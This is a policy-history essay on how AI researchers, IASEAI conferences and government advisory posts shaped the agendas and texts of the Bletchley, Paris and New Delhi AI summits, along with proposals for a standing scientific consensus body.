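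The scientists' freedom of speech was restricted less than might be feared, but they also gained less than their access suggests. The Ditchley and Beijing dialogues had far smaller audiences, but their participants had to agree on a text, which officials could then accept or reject. A government-backed conference can also produce an agreed text, as the Singapore meeting of April 2025 did with its research priorities.

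The French and Indian organisers could have asked their speakers for a page of shared conclusions, even if it only recorded where LeCun and Bengio disagreed and which experiments might settle the matter. The French organisers would have needed to hold their conference by about November 2024, before negotiations on the Paris statement began, to affect its text. The conference would have attracted less press coverage then, and probably fewer ministers.

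## The researchers' own conference: IASEAI in Paris

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, the same days as the Science Days. The association had become a legal entity three months earlier. The conference's organisers chose their own speakers and subjects and could make demands in their own name, but the French government hadn't asked for the conference and had no obligation to respond to it.

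### Founders and money

IASEAI grew out of the Bletchley summit, according to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that later joined it. Stuart Russell began chairing a steering committee in May 2024 to create "a global civil-society voice" for safe and ethical AI, because progress towards international cooperation had stalled. That seems a little early to say, since governments met in Seoul the same month. The committee incorporated the association as a non-profit in November 2024, and Russell became its president.

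Many of the founders already knew one another. doc.surf's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* lists 14 people on the steering committee besides Russell, including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Those three and Russell had convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley, and all four had signed the risk paper in *Science*, as had another committee member, Gillian Hadfield. The committee also includes Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social and environmental harms; Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Francesca Rossi of IBM.

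Much of IASEAI's known funding comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, sits on IASEAI's steering committee. In *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), the institute announced a grant of $1.85 million for general support five days before the conference. It added $1.95 million in July 2026, according to a notice with the same title (2026).

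The association doesn't accept gifts from companies, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an unofficial summary of a webinar. But employees of Microsoft and IBM helped set it up, so its independence is only financial. The summary also describes IASEAI as run entirely by volunteers, which is hard to reconcile with grants of this size.

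### Two groups that had been at odds

The words "safe" and "ethical" in the name refer to two research communities. AI safety researchers mostly study how very capable systems could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. AI ethics researchers mostly study existing harms, such as discrimination and surveillance. The two groups compete for the same officials' attention, and each has accused the other of worrying about the wrong things.

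Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, took part in one of their sharpest disputes. It began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked developers in an open letter to stop training the most powerful AI systems for six months. Russell and Bengio signed the letter, which cited a paper Mitchell had co-written. She and her co-authors objected that it dwelt on imagined future dangers and ignored the damage companies were doing now. Less than two years later, Mitchell gave a keynote at the conference of IASEAI, which the institute was funding.

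The groups have a practical reason to work together. According to CDAC Network, IASEAI wants enforceable rules that go beyond industry self-regulation, and both groups need these. A regulator has to be able to inspect a system and penalise false claims about it, whether the problem is biased hiring or a model that deceives its developer. Governments can also put off regulation more easily while experts argue about which harms come first.

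The alliance has lasted so far. Mitchell now sits on a committee of IASEAI's council with her colleague Sasha Luccioni and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has become an affiliate, although its scholars had welcomed the Paris statement's move away from earlier summits' focus on safety.

### What the speakers argued

Admission was free but by invitation. People applied with a statement of interest or a proposal for a talk or poster, according to the announcement in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. This gave the organisers some control over the audience as well as the programme, though anyone could watch the livestream. The conference had more than 40 talks. The OECD (2025) advertised its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, as a speaker alongside three Nobel laureates: Geoffrey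 Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa.

Hinton, who spoke remotely, asked whether language models understand what they write. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* gives the fullest account of his argument. He compared the dispute to the early arguments about climate change and thought scientists had to settle it or they would misjudge what the systems can do. In his view, a language model doesn't store sentences but treats words like Lego blocks that can change shape, adjusting the meaning of each to fit the words around it. Critics call this autocomplete, but Hinton replied that human memory works the same way. People reconstruct an event each time they recall it, and often get details wrong while keeping the overall meaning.

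Hinton then described an advantage that AI has over people. People pass on knowledge in small pieces, by talking or writing, while identical copies of a model can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned by exchanging trillions of bits. He concluded that AI would overtake people, and called this "very scary".

His comparison with memory shows that a model's mistakes don't rule out understanding, but it doesn't prove that the model understands. His point about sharing is stronger because it holds whatever "understanding" means, but it applies mainly to training, since most models don't keep learning once customers are using them. Later that day, Yann LeCun was much more critical of language models at the Science Days, a separate event, so neither man had to answer the other.

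The argument most relevant to governments was whether anyone should build AGI at all. In SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), an attendee who builds an AI product for caregivers recounts that Bengio traced his alarm to his first experience with ChatGPT. Bengio now favours "tool AI", tightly constrained systems that help people with their work. Tegmark agreed, and wanted companies to submit their models for inspection before release, as drug makers submit medicines. In an interview with The News International, he used nuclear reactors to make the same point, since nobody can build one near Paris without first making a case to the government.

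Mitchell reached a similar conclusion on ethical grounds, saying that "fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed". She and three colleagues at Hugging Face had just published a paper with that title. They argued that the more control a user gives a system, the more ways it can harm people, for instance by leaking private information or acting on false information. This argument applies even to systems that are not superhuman and have no goals of their own, so it may persuade people who find Bengio's fears far-fetched.

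A ban would still need a workable definition. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, pointed out that autonomous agents have long operated in finance. Regulators would have to distinguish these from the systems that worry Mitchell, and developers would have a strong incentive to describe new agents as tools.

Stiglitz doubted that companies would build safe systems if left to the market. Adam Smith's invisible hand often seems invisible, he said, because "it's not there". In his view, the pursuit of profit benefits society only under certain conditions, and companies whose interests conflict with society's will probably build AI that also conflicts with society's interests. He said regulation can help but will always be imperfect, so "getting alignment is essentially impossible".

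That last step goes too far if it means that regulation isn't worthwhile. Drug companies also pursue profit, and imperfect rules have still made medicines much safer. Stiglitz's argument does weaken the case for voluntary commitments, which rely on the companies whose incentives he distrusts. Michael Jordan had also started from economics at the Science Days, but he wanted regulators to design better markets. Stiglitz was more pessimistic about how much any design could achieve.

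Hadfield accepted the objection that governments know too little to regulate as far as its premise went, telling a panel that "we don't currently know" which limits and standards to set. But she argued that governments could still build the capacity to respond, so that they wouldn't have to start from nothing once the evidence was clearer. The registration of models, which she and her co-authors had requested in *Science*, is a good example. A register doesn't forbid anything, but a government without one may not know which companies to call in an emergency.

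Some of the talks were much more technical. Evi Micha examined how developers combine the preferences of many people when they train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a function that gives each answer a numerical reward. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

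1 / (1 + e<sup>r(B) − r(A)</sup>),

where r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, about 73 percent of comparisons should favour A.

The developer fits one set of rewards to everyone's choices, as if they all came from a single person who sometimes makes mistakes. Micha showed that this can violate basic principles of social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences. One principle is that if everyone prefers A to B, the combined ranking should put A above B. The method can violate even this because it calculates rewards from a limited set of features, so changing the reward for one answer also changes the rewards for others. The rewards that best fit all the choices may therefore put B above A even when everyone prefers A. Micha proposed new rules that avoid such failures.

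Developers also have to choose whose preferences to collect, a question that better mathematics doesn't settle. Giada Pistilli of Hugging Face presented a poster on a dataset for testing how language models respond to questions on which cultures differ. Her team gathered the questions by hand through its own networks instead of scraping them from the internet. Micha's work would usually count as safety research and Pistilli's as ethics, but a developer would need both to decide what a model should treat as a good answer.

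Ethics took up less of the programme than the speaker list suggests. SCTY's attendee found that safety and governance dominated, while the environment was less prominent. Crawford did speak about the environment and warned that greater efficiency can increase total consumption. As a hypothetical example, if a new chip halved the energy per query but the lower price tripled the number of queries, total energy use would rise by half.

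### The call to action

On the last day IASEAI issued a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public, which it said came from the conference's research and discussions. The organisers must have prepared some of the text beforehand to publish it so quickly. Russell said that highly capable AI would probably be "the biggest event in human history" and that the world had to make sure it wasn't the last. He also said the "cooperative spirit" of the summit series gave him hope.

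The table compares five of the association's demands with the statement that governments endorsed four days later. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary includes the first three demands.

| Demand in the call to action | Counterpart in the Paris statement | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise how significant the new developments in AI are | Governments call AI's rapid development "a major paradigm shift" | Yes, though without the danger |
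| Prevent AI from disrupting institutions and society | Observatories to study AI's effects on jobs; further work on information integrity | Partial |
| Increase publicly funded research | An observatory on AI's energy use, but no target for research funding | Weak |
| Adopt binding safety standards | Governments note the companies' voluntary commitments | None |
| Cooperate globally | "Reinforcing international cooperation" is one of the main priorities | Yes |

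Business Standard (2025) quotes the priorities in full, and the Prime Minister of Canada published the passage about a paradigm shift. None of these matches is evidence of influence. The EU had approved the statement the day before IASEAI issued its call. The demands that match are so general that almost any government would have agreed to them. The statement contains no binding standards, which would have burdened governments and companies.

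### Two conferences on the same days

| | Science Days | IASEAI |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Institut Polytechnique de Paris, within France's official programme | The association itself, with the OECD as host |
| Size | 94 speakers, more than 3,800 participants | More than 40 talks; "thousands of participants", according to CDAC Network |
| Access to officials | French ministers and President Macron's summit envoy | The OECD's secretary-general and the UN's technology envoy |
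| View of AGI | Jordan called claims that it was near "hype"; LeCun wanted a different kind of AI | Hinton expected AI to overtake people; Bengio and Tegmark didn't want companies to build AGI |
| Output | Recorded talks and interviews | Recorded talks and a ten-point call to action |

IASEAI's attendance figure probably includes people who watched online, so it isn't comparable with the French one.

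Bengio is the only person listed as a main speaker at both the IASEAI conference and the Science Days. He gave a keynote at IASEAI on the risks of autonomous agents, according to ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that took part, and presented his safety report at the Science Days. He then spoke at the summit on the Monday, in a session on safe and trustworthy AI with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit*. His place at the summit probably did not depend on IASEAI, because governments had already made him chair of the safety report.

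OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, sent people to both conferences and described both as part of the summit's "Science Days". The mistake is understandable. The IASEAI conference was private, but its prestigious venue and its dates made it look almost official, and the OECD listed it among its own events for the summit week. Looking official may have helped IASEAI attract speakers and journalists, but it gave the association no part in the negotiations.

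The OECD was also pursuing a milder policy than its guests. It had scheduled the launch of a reporting framework in the same complex for late on the second morning. Developers use the framework to report how they apply the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI. IASEAI called for binding standards later the same day.

An attendee from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that supports regulation, described the discussions as "focused and urgent" in *IASEAI '25* (2025) but complained that the conference had "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety". The attendee argued that the debate also had to include people who oppose regulation because they worry about growth, national security or government interference. US Vice-President JD Vance had just warned at the summit that too much regulation could "strangle" AI. IASEAI doesn't seem to have answered the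 criticism publicly.

The criticism is fair as far as opponents of regulation are concerned, although the association could have pointed to its mix of safety and ethics researchers, who were far from unanimous, and to speakers from Google DeepMind and Meta. The timetable made the problem worse because Jordan and LeCun, two of the most prominent scientists who doubted that AGI was near, were speaking outside the city on the same days. Researchers in Paris mostly had to choose between the two conferences, so there was less disagreement at each than there would have been at a joint one.

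### UNESCO House, after New Delhi

IASEAI held its second conference in Paris as well, although the summit had moved to India. The conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO House, as Werner (2026) announced in *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI'26*. The New Delhi declaration came out three days before the conference opened, so the organisers can't have planned the event to influence it.

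More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the conference, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. Forbes called it the most important AI governance meeting of the year, which is generous given that no government made any commitments there. The article also mistakenly placed the Indian summit in Mumbai instead of New Delhi.

By then IASEAI looked more like an ordinary academic society. AAAI Press, the publishing arm of a long-established AI association, handled the accepted papers, so researchers could attend to get a publication whether or not a summit was near. The conference still covered ethics. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* reported a panel on human rights and an index of how well countries' AI policies respect democratic values. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris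 for International Conference* reported calls for international red lines, which the scientists' dialogue in Beijing had first defined two years earlier.

Russell had set out the association's own priorities in the January webinar. According to the summary by Stellar Moments, the council had selected them from about 50 proposals:

- a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine
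- privacy standards for conversations with AI
- limits on lethal autonomous weapons, possibly with a rule for IASEAI's members like the American Medical Association's ban on taking part in executions
- red lines for AI behaviour, such as copying itself, advising on biological weapons or impersonating people, with proof of compliance before deployment
- protection for children against systems that make them emotionally dependent

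The list combines both communities' concerns, but some items would be far easier to achieve than others. The EU's AI Act already requires many systems to reveal that they are machines. The red lines are much stricter. For human extinction, Russell suggested a maximum risk of perhaps one in 100 million per year, and nobody can calculate that risk for a language model whose workings researchers don't understand. Requiring proof that a model stays below that limit would therefore keep today's most capable models off the market. Russell seems willing to accept this, since he thinks the industry may have to give up training huge opaque networks.

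He also argued for legal liability, which might achieve some of the same things without a regulator who understands the technology. If companies had to pay for the harm they cause, they would need insurance, and insurers would demand safety measures before covering them. American insurers did something similar for electricity by backing Underwriters Laboratories, which tests and certifies products. Liability could work well for frequent, limited harms, but it is less reliable for a catastrophe, because the damage could far exceed what the company and its insurer could pay. Since a company can't lose more than it owns, it also has less reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

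IASEAI evidently no longer needs a nearby summit to attract people to its conference, but its president still went to the summit. On 20 February, four days before the Paris conference began, Russell spoke in New Delhi at a session organised by AI Safety Connect, which holds meetings for officials, companies and academics at AI summits and during the UN General Assembly. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises the session. Although researchers can publish papers and recruit members anywhere, they have only a few chances a year to meet ministers and their advisers at gatherings about AI.

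IASEAI doesn't appear to have issued a second call to action in February, although the later date would have suited an attempt to influence the next summit. The Geneva summit was sixteen months away and the Swiss government hadn't yet set its priorities, so a short list of demands could have affected the agenda.

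## Researchers inside the host governments' teams

IASEAI's founders tried to influence the summits from outside. Other researchers took posts with the host governments, so they could talk to officials months before anyone drafted a declaration. That access ought to achieve more than an open letter, but its effect is hard to measure because governments choose their own advisers. A prime minister who already wants a summit about safety will tend to hire people who worry about it, so a summit that reflects their views is weak evidence that they influenced it. The dates of the appointments help to distinguish advisers who changed a government's plans from those hired because they already agreed with them.

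| Who | Post | In place by | What the host had announced by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | AI researcher in the UK's science department | April 2023 | Nothing about a summit |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the UK's AI taskforce | June 2023 | The summit, in the same month |
| Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano | The taskforce's advisory board | 7 September 2023 | The summit's five objectives, three days earlier |
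| Anne Bouverot, Philippe Aghion and 13 others | France's AI commission | 19 September 2023 | Nothing about a French summit |
| Anne Bouverot | President Macron's envoy for the summit | March 2024 | France as a future host |

### Who was in place before Bletchley

Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Summit in June 2023. A month earlier, according to Ritchie and colleagues, the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had discussed existential risk with him and argued that the UK could lead an international summit on AI governance. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three company heads signed it, as did Hinton. The company heads had the most direct access to Sunak, and nearly all the academics who advised the government started doing so after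 the statement came out.

Rajkumar is the only researcher on record who was inside the government early enough to have had a say in the summit's theme. He had paused his doctorate to join the science department in April. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described him as the only frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants when Hogarth arrived in June, and said he had "materially influenced" the UK's work on frontier safety. Hogarth wrote this partly to attract recruits, and he didn't claim that Rajkumar had chosen the theme.

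Hogarth himself is a technology entrepreneur. He had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause in AI training, and had written that regulation might be needed to slow the race towards artificial general intelligence. The government had given the taskforce £100 million mainly to build British AI capabilities, and shifted its focus to safety when it appointed him. His appointment therefore looks more like a result of Sunak's change of mind than its cause.

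Bengio and Christiano, an AI alignment specialist who used to work at OpenAI, joined the advisory board too late to influence the theme. They could still have influenced the declaration, because the board's vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. Clifford and his colleague Jonathan Black began formal talks with other countries and the leading companies in early September, according to the official *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The rest of the board came mostly from national security and included the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

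The taskforce also hired the Oxford computer scientist Yarin Gal as research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan its research before the summit. Other recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety organisations, including the centre that Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. Some of its partners studied AI's social effects or conventional cybersecurity, but researchers who worried about extreme risks were much better represented than those who thought these worries were exaggerated.

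The summit opened with demonstrations by the taskforce, according to the AI Safety Institute. The UK government had also prepared a discussion paper for participants, *Frontier AI*, with Bengio and Christiano among its eight expert reviewers. Another reviewer, Arvind Narayanan, signed the openness letter that month. The reviewers only provided comments, and *Frontier AI* states that it doesn't represent their views. When the UK government (2023) made Bengio chair of the scientific report, he had been advising the government for at least eight weeks. That may have helped him get the role, though he was an obvious candidate anyway.

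The best evidence that a post influenced a summit text is the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation". In September 2023 the UK's taskforce named as a partner ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and used the phrase to describe what it had assessed in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Eight months later, ministers used the same phrase at the Seoul summit, which the UK co-hosted. One of the two host governments had therefore already worked with evaluators and used their term. However, no public document shows who put it into the ministers' draft, and it is only one item in a list of risks.

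Being invited to Bletchley mattered less, because Sunak had chosen the subject five months before the summit. Clifford planned for about 100 people, divided roughly equally among ministers, company heads, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Nine days before the summit, Byline Times (2023) complained that the public still could not find out who was coming. The list that the UK government eventually published has 46 organisations under academia and civil society, including 17 universities or parts of universities. Among the 46 are the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, but also AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Mozilla Foundation, all of which either thought the focus on extreme risks too narrow or had backed the openness letter.

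The UK government's list for Seoul again includes the Future of Life Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI. By then the agenda had widened beyond safety, although the same organisations were present.

### From the openness letter to the Élysée

Three French signatories of Mozilla's openness letter held official positions that could have helped them influence the Paris summit. Jean-Noël Barrot signed as minister for digital affairs and was foreign minister by the time of the summit. Bruno Sportisse signed as head of Inria, the national computing institute. His link to the summit is through Inria, which later endorsed the Paris statement, and there is no record that he helped draft it. Bouverot signed under the name of the École normale supérieure, whose board she chairs, and later organised the summit.

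The French government had set up its AI commission, with Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion as co-chairs, six weeks before the letter came out, so she didn't owe her influence to the letter. Three more of the commission's 15 members signed it: Yann LeCun, Arthur Mensch and Cédric O. The commission's report, *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), argues that an open ecosystem encourages innovation and can contribute to the security of AI systems. The letter makes much the same argument, and the simplest explanation is that some of the same people were behind both.

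In March 2024, the month the AI commission published its report, Macron asked Bouverot to organise the summit, according to the French United Nations association (AFNU, 2025). On 26 March she was still answering the Assemblée nationale's questions as the commission's co-chair (*Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). By 19 July the podcast Washington AI Network (2024) was introducing her as the leader of an "AI Action Summit", so France had changed the summit's name more than six months before the leaders met. A week later she called for action in Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024).

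Whether Bouverot counts as a researcher is debatable. She has a doctorate in computer science, but then spent more than 20 years at the telecommunications company Orange and ran the mobile operators' association GSMA and the security company Morpho, according to Tokyo Forum's *Anne Bouverot*. Similarly, the commission had twice as many technology executives as academics, so its success is partly evidence of what executives can achieve when a government asks for their advice.

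### What became of the AI commission's proposals

The AI commission had different priorities from the British hosts. It wrote that current AI systems would not end humanity, "contrary to the horror scenarios put forward by some", and that talk of existential risk had prevailed at Bletchley. It recognised dangers such as cyberattacks, disinformation and discrimination, and in its executive summary it particularly emphasised the concentration of technology in a few hands.

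The commissioners wanted the French summit to make progress on AI for the common good, innovation in an open ecosystem, the future of work, and safe and secure systems, and to lay the foundations for global governance. The summit's five themes match these five aims almost one for one. None of the scientists' letters or consensus papers matches a summit agenda nearly as well. The commission also proposed an international project to assess AI's effects on employment, and the governments in Paris asked for a network of observatories to study the same effects.

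The commission made three larger international proposals, and only the public-interest fund became a major summit outcome. The commission wanted it to spend about €500 million a year on free and open AI services, independent research and innovation in fields such as health and the environment. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* describes a very similar project, the Current AI foundation, which was launched at the summit. It started with $400 million from the French government, philanthropies and companies including Google and Salesforce, less than the commission wanted for a single year. Martin Tisné leads the foundation and Mensch is among its backers, and both had sat on the commission.

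The second proposal, "1% AI", asked everyone who invests heavily in computing power to give developing countries access to 1 percent of it. If all €109 billion of the investment announced in Paris had gone into computing, 1 percent would have been worth about €1.1 billion. The Paris statement, in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, includes the related concern of bridging digital divides, but it does not commit any investor to sharing computing power.

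The commission's most ambitious proposal was a World AI Organization. States and intergovernmental bodies would have had half the seats, and representatives of research, public-interest bodies, companies and local territories the other half. The commissioners thought governments alone couldn't govern a technology that private companies develop, but they also rejected a body of only companies and civil society. The organisation would have set binding standards for AI systems and audits, assessed the state of knowledge as the UN's climate panel does, and chosen priorities for public-interest projects. The commission kept the fund separate because it saw a conflict of interest in one body both setting standards and distributing money.

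France got the fund, Current AI, but not the organisation. In July 2024 Gaël Varoquaux, one of the academics on the commission, presented the plan in Shanghai. His slides, *AI impact, futures stakes, and governance* (2024), no longer described the standards as binding, although slides leave out a lot. The French foreign ministry later listed "effective and inclusive" global governance among the summit's objectives, but the list did not propose a new body. A treaty to create one would have been very hard to negotiate in eleven months, whereas Current AI needed only donors.

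Other French-speaking critics objected to the choice of experts. A draft summary of a *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report* accused the commission of disregarding, without giving a reason, a significant portion of AI experts. The draft leaves the number of supporters blank, so it's unclear how many people agreed. The draft suggests that the people left out of the French process resembled those well represented in the British one.

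### The New Delhi working groups

Much less information is available about New Delhi. India's declaration lists the governments that endorsed it but not the people who prepared it. Researchers had their clearest roles at the symposium, which took place too late to affect the text.

A seat on one of the summit's preparatory working groups would have come early enough for a researcher to influence the text, but wouldn't prove much on its own. More than 700 people took part in the five groups for Paris, and an ordinary member had far less influence than Bouverot, who ran the process. Showing that a researcher changed the Indian text would require a proposal in that person's name and a draft that changed after it.

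India's officials had better access because their government had co-chaired the Paris summit and its working group on global governance, which gave them a year's experience of how a host assembles a summit. That experience is a more likely source of India's broad agenda than any single adviser, though India would probably have chosen a broad agenda anyway because it wanted to speak for developing countries.

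### Why the agenda moved from safety to investment and access

Before the Paris summit, Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* observed that safety was no longer the central pillar. The AI commission's advice may explain this, as may France's economic aims, but the two are hard to separate because the commission also made the economic case. Its members calculated that Americans were investing 20 times as much in AI as the French. They recommended a €10 billion investment fund, public spending of €5 billion a year for five years and a push to make France a major location for computing power. The €109 billion announced around the summit closely fits these recommendations, though they may not have led to it.

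Economic ambition alone doesn't lead to a summit like the one in Paris. Sunak also wanted growth, and in a March 2023 white paper his government promised to make Britain an "AI superpower" and warned that early regulation could stifle innovation. He still chose safety for Bletchley because he had come to believe in the extreme risks, or at least saw a diplomatic role for Britain in addressing them, while the French advisers thought those risks were exaggerated.

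The change of government in Washington fits the dates worse than the other explanations. France had adopted the word "action" by July 2024, more than three months before Donald Trump won the election, and EU countries had approved the statement five days before Vice-President JD Vance gave the Paris summit's best-remembered speech on 11 February 2025. Vance told the leaders that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also warned Europeans against excessive regulation.

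French organisers may have anticipated a Trump victory, or changed the wording of the drafts they circulated in January. The text is evidence against the second possibility, because France kept the language on inclusivity and the environment that the US government disliked, according to CSIS. The French were certainly thinking about American competition. At a parliamentary hearing with Bouverot days before the summit, the committee's chairman turned almost at once to an investment plan that Trump had announced (Assemblée nationale, 2025).

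Vance's speech is a better explanation for the New Delhi declaration, which never mentions safety. India had a year to take account of the new American position, and the US signed the declaration. This isn't proof, because China, Russia and dozens of developing countries also had to accept the text.

Wider participation had a similar effect. Governments without a large AI company tend to care more about access to the technology than about how the most advanced models behave. Macron and Bouverot opened the summit by stressing inclusivity, according to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025), and the statement's passages on digital divides reflect this. But the working groups of some 30 countries and international institutions started only after the commission had proposed its four directions, and France decided whom to invite. The newcomers therefore probably did more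 to strengthen the new agenda than to create it.

The last explanation is that governments had grown tired of hearing about extreme risk. Velasco and colleagues acknowledged that a summit on the safety of advanced AI might seem too negative and neglect the benefits. They added that opportunities had already joined the agenda at Seoul, under the same British government that had hosted Bletchley. Fatigue doesn't explain France's position, because France had disagreed from the start. According to the AI commission, the French delegation had emphasised AI's benefits at Bletchley.

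| Explanation | Early enough for Paris? | Trace in the outcome | Access to the drafters | Likely without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI commission's advice | Yes, March 2024 | Close match with the themes; Current AI; observatories on jobs | Its co-chair organised the summit | A broader agenda, yes; the fund in this form, less so |
| France's economic aims | Yes | €109 billion in announced investment | They were the host's own | A summit without investment deals is hard to imagine |
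| The new US administration | No for the themes, barely for the wording | Little in Paris, more in New Delhi | Yes, but the US didn't sign in Paris | Yes, in Paris |
| Wider participation | Partly | Passages on inclusivity and digital divides | Through the working groups | Yes, though with less emphasis on access |
| Weariness with extreme risk | Yes, as a French objection since 2023 | Safety reduced to a short passage | Through the commission | Probably, given France's other aims |

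The documents establish the dates, who held which posts, and the similarity between the commission's ideas and the summit's themes. They don't show that Macron or Bouverot chose any theme because the commission had recommended it. That is a strong inference, though, because Bouverot had just finished writing the recommendations when she was put in charge of the summit.

Clifford's career is a reason for caution about how much influence government posts give. He was close to power under two prime ministers, but each of them set the question he worked on. Under Sunak, he led the preparations for a summit on AI's dangers. The next government asked him to look for ways to profit from AI, and his AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 called for more investment in infrastructure and skills while keeping the safety institute's testing.

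## Proposals to give AI science a permanent body

Researchers who advise a host government usually lose their access to it when the summit moves to another country. The International AI Safety Report has continued as hosts have changed, but it gets a new deadline whenever another government sets a summit date. Researchers have proposed several bodies that would keep working between summits, and the UN has set one up.

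### Bommasani's plan for NeurIPS

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, divides what scientists can do for policymakers into producing evidence, summarizing it and forming a consensus about it. Many people produce evidence, and NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, received more than 25,000 papers in 2025. But there are still gaps, such as the shortage of data on what people use general-purpose models for. The International AI Safety Report summarizes the evidence, and Bommasani, who helped write it, thinks nobody does this better. However, he finds no established process for forming a consensus, which he defines as general agreement among experts as rigorous evidence builds up.

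The report can record an agreement that already exists, but Bommasani wouldn't also use it to create one, because each edition already takes more than a hundred people many months. He rules out the summits for this too, because he thinks their discussions don't go deep enough and they are too exposed to politics. He contrasts JD Vance's speech in Paris with the one at the 2023 summit by Kamala Harris, Vance's predecessor as US vice-president, who spoke of addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk".

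The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling severe risks but doesn't define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts don't agree on what the state of the art is. It compares two leading proposals. One traces scenarios from a hazard to the resulting harm and estimates the likelihood and severity of each. The other uses a Bayesian network, a map of causes and effects in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. For example, a hacker can steal data only after breaking in. The paper also lists open questions, which a workshop with 22 experts helped to produce, but doesn't try to answer them. A developer that follows the code must therefore choose a method without knowing whether regulators will accept it.

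Bommasani gives two similar examples: which tests of AI models regulators should trust, and which measure should determine whether a law applies to a model. President Biden's executive order used computing power as its measure, requiring developers to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, others consider them a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only with more direct measures. Scientists could try to agree on how well each measure predicts danger and what it costs to apply, and leave governments to decide how much to demand of companies.

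He thinks NeurIPS should organise this work. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, so an agreement reached there would represent the field better than a letter by a few dozen invited signatories. IASEAI might be suitable one day, but it is too new. Bommasani suggests starting with cheap pilots that NeurIPS could drop if they failed:

- a working group that meets throughout the year and presents its conclusions at the conference
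- a special track for papers that survey scientists' views or examine why studies conflict
- debates in the main programme, with surveys of the community before and after

Some researchers will object that policy is outside NeurIPS's scope. Bommasani replies that the conference already accepts policy papers, and that he would avoid broad ideological questions, such as whether governments should regulate AI now. Others will say the field is too divided, since some experts expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027 and others regard it as a normal technology. He answers that climate scientists were divided too, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. He cites the growing agreement to judge openness by its "marginal risk", or added danger. That agreement hasn't ended the dispute over open-weight models, however.

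Bommasani's answer on industry influence is weaker. Companies fund much of NeurIPS and are well represented among its leaders and participants. He would manage this much as the conference manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to someone else, which is harder to do with a threshold when a large part of the field works for, or takes money from, the companies it would regulate.

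### The climate panel as a model

Bommasani takes his model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988. Its assessments go through roughly five steps:

1. Governments and organisations nominate experts. A bureau selects the authors for their expertise, while balancing regions, genders, institutions and disciplines.
2. The authors join one of three working groups, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, or on limiting climate change.
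3. Outside reviewers comment on the drafts in several rounds.
4. The authors settle disagreements by discussion and don't vote. If they remain uncertain, they use calibrated language, in which each term stands for a range of probabilities. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66 percent.
5. Governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists can veto a change that doesn't reflect the scientific consensus.

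AI science could gain a good deal from the last two steps, calibrated language and line-by-line approval. With calibrated language, a minister could see how probable an outcome is, whereas the Safety Report often presents opposing opinions together. Line-by-line approval gives governments a stake in the findings, and in climate negotiations they are then not supposed to reopen them. The governments in Paris and New Delhi could leave the Safety Report out of their texts partly because they had never formally endorsed its contents.

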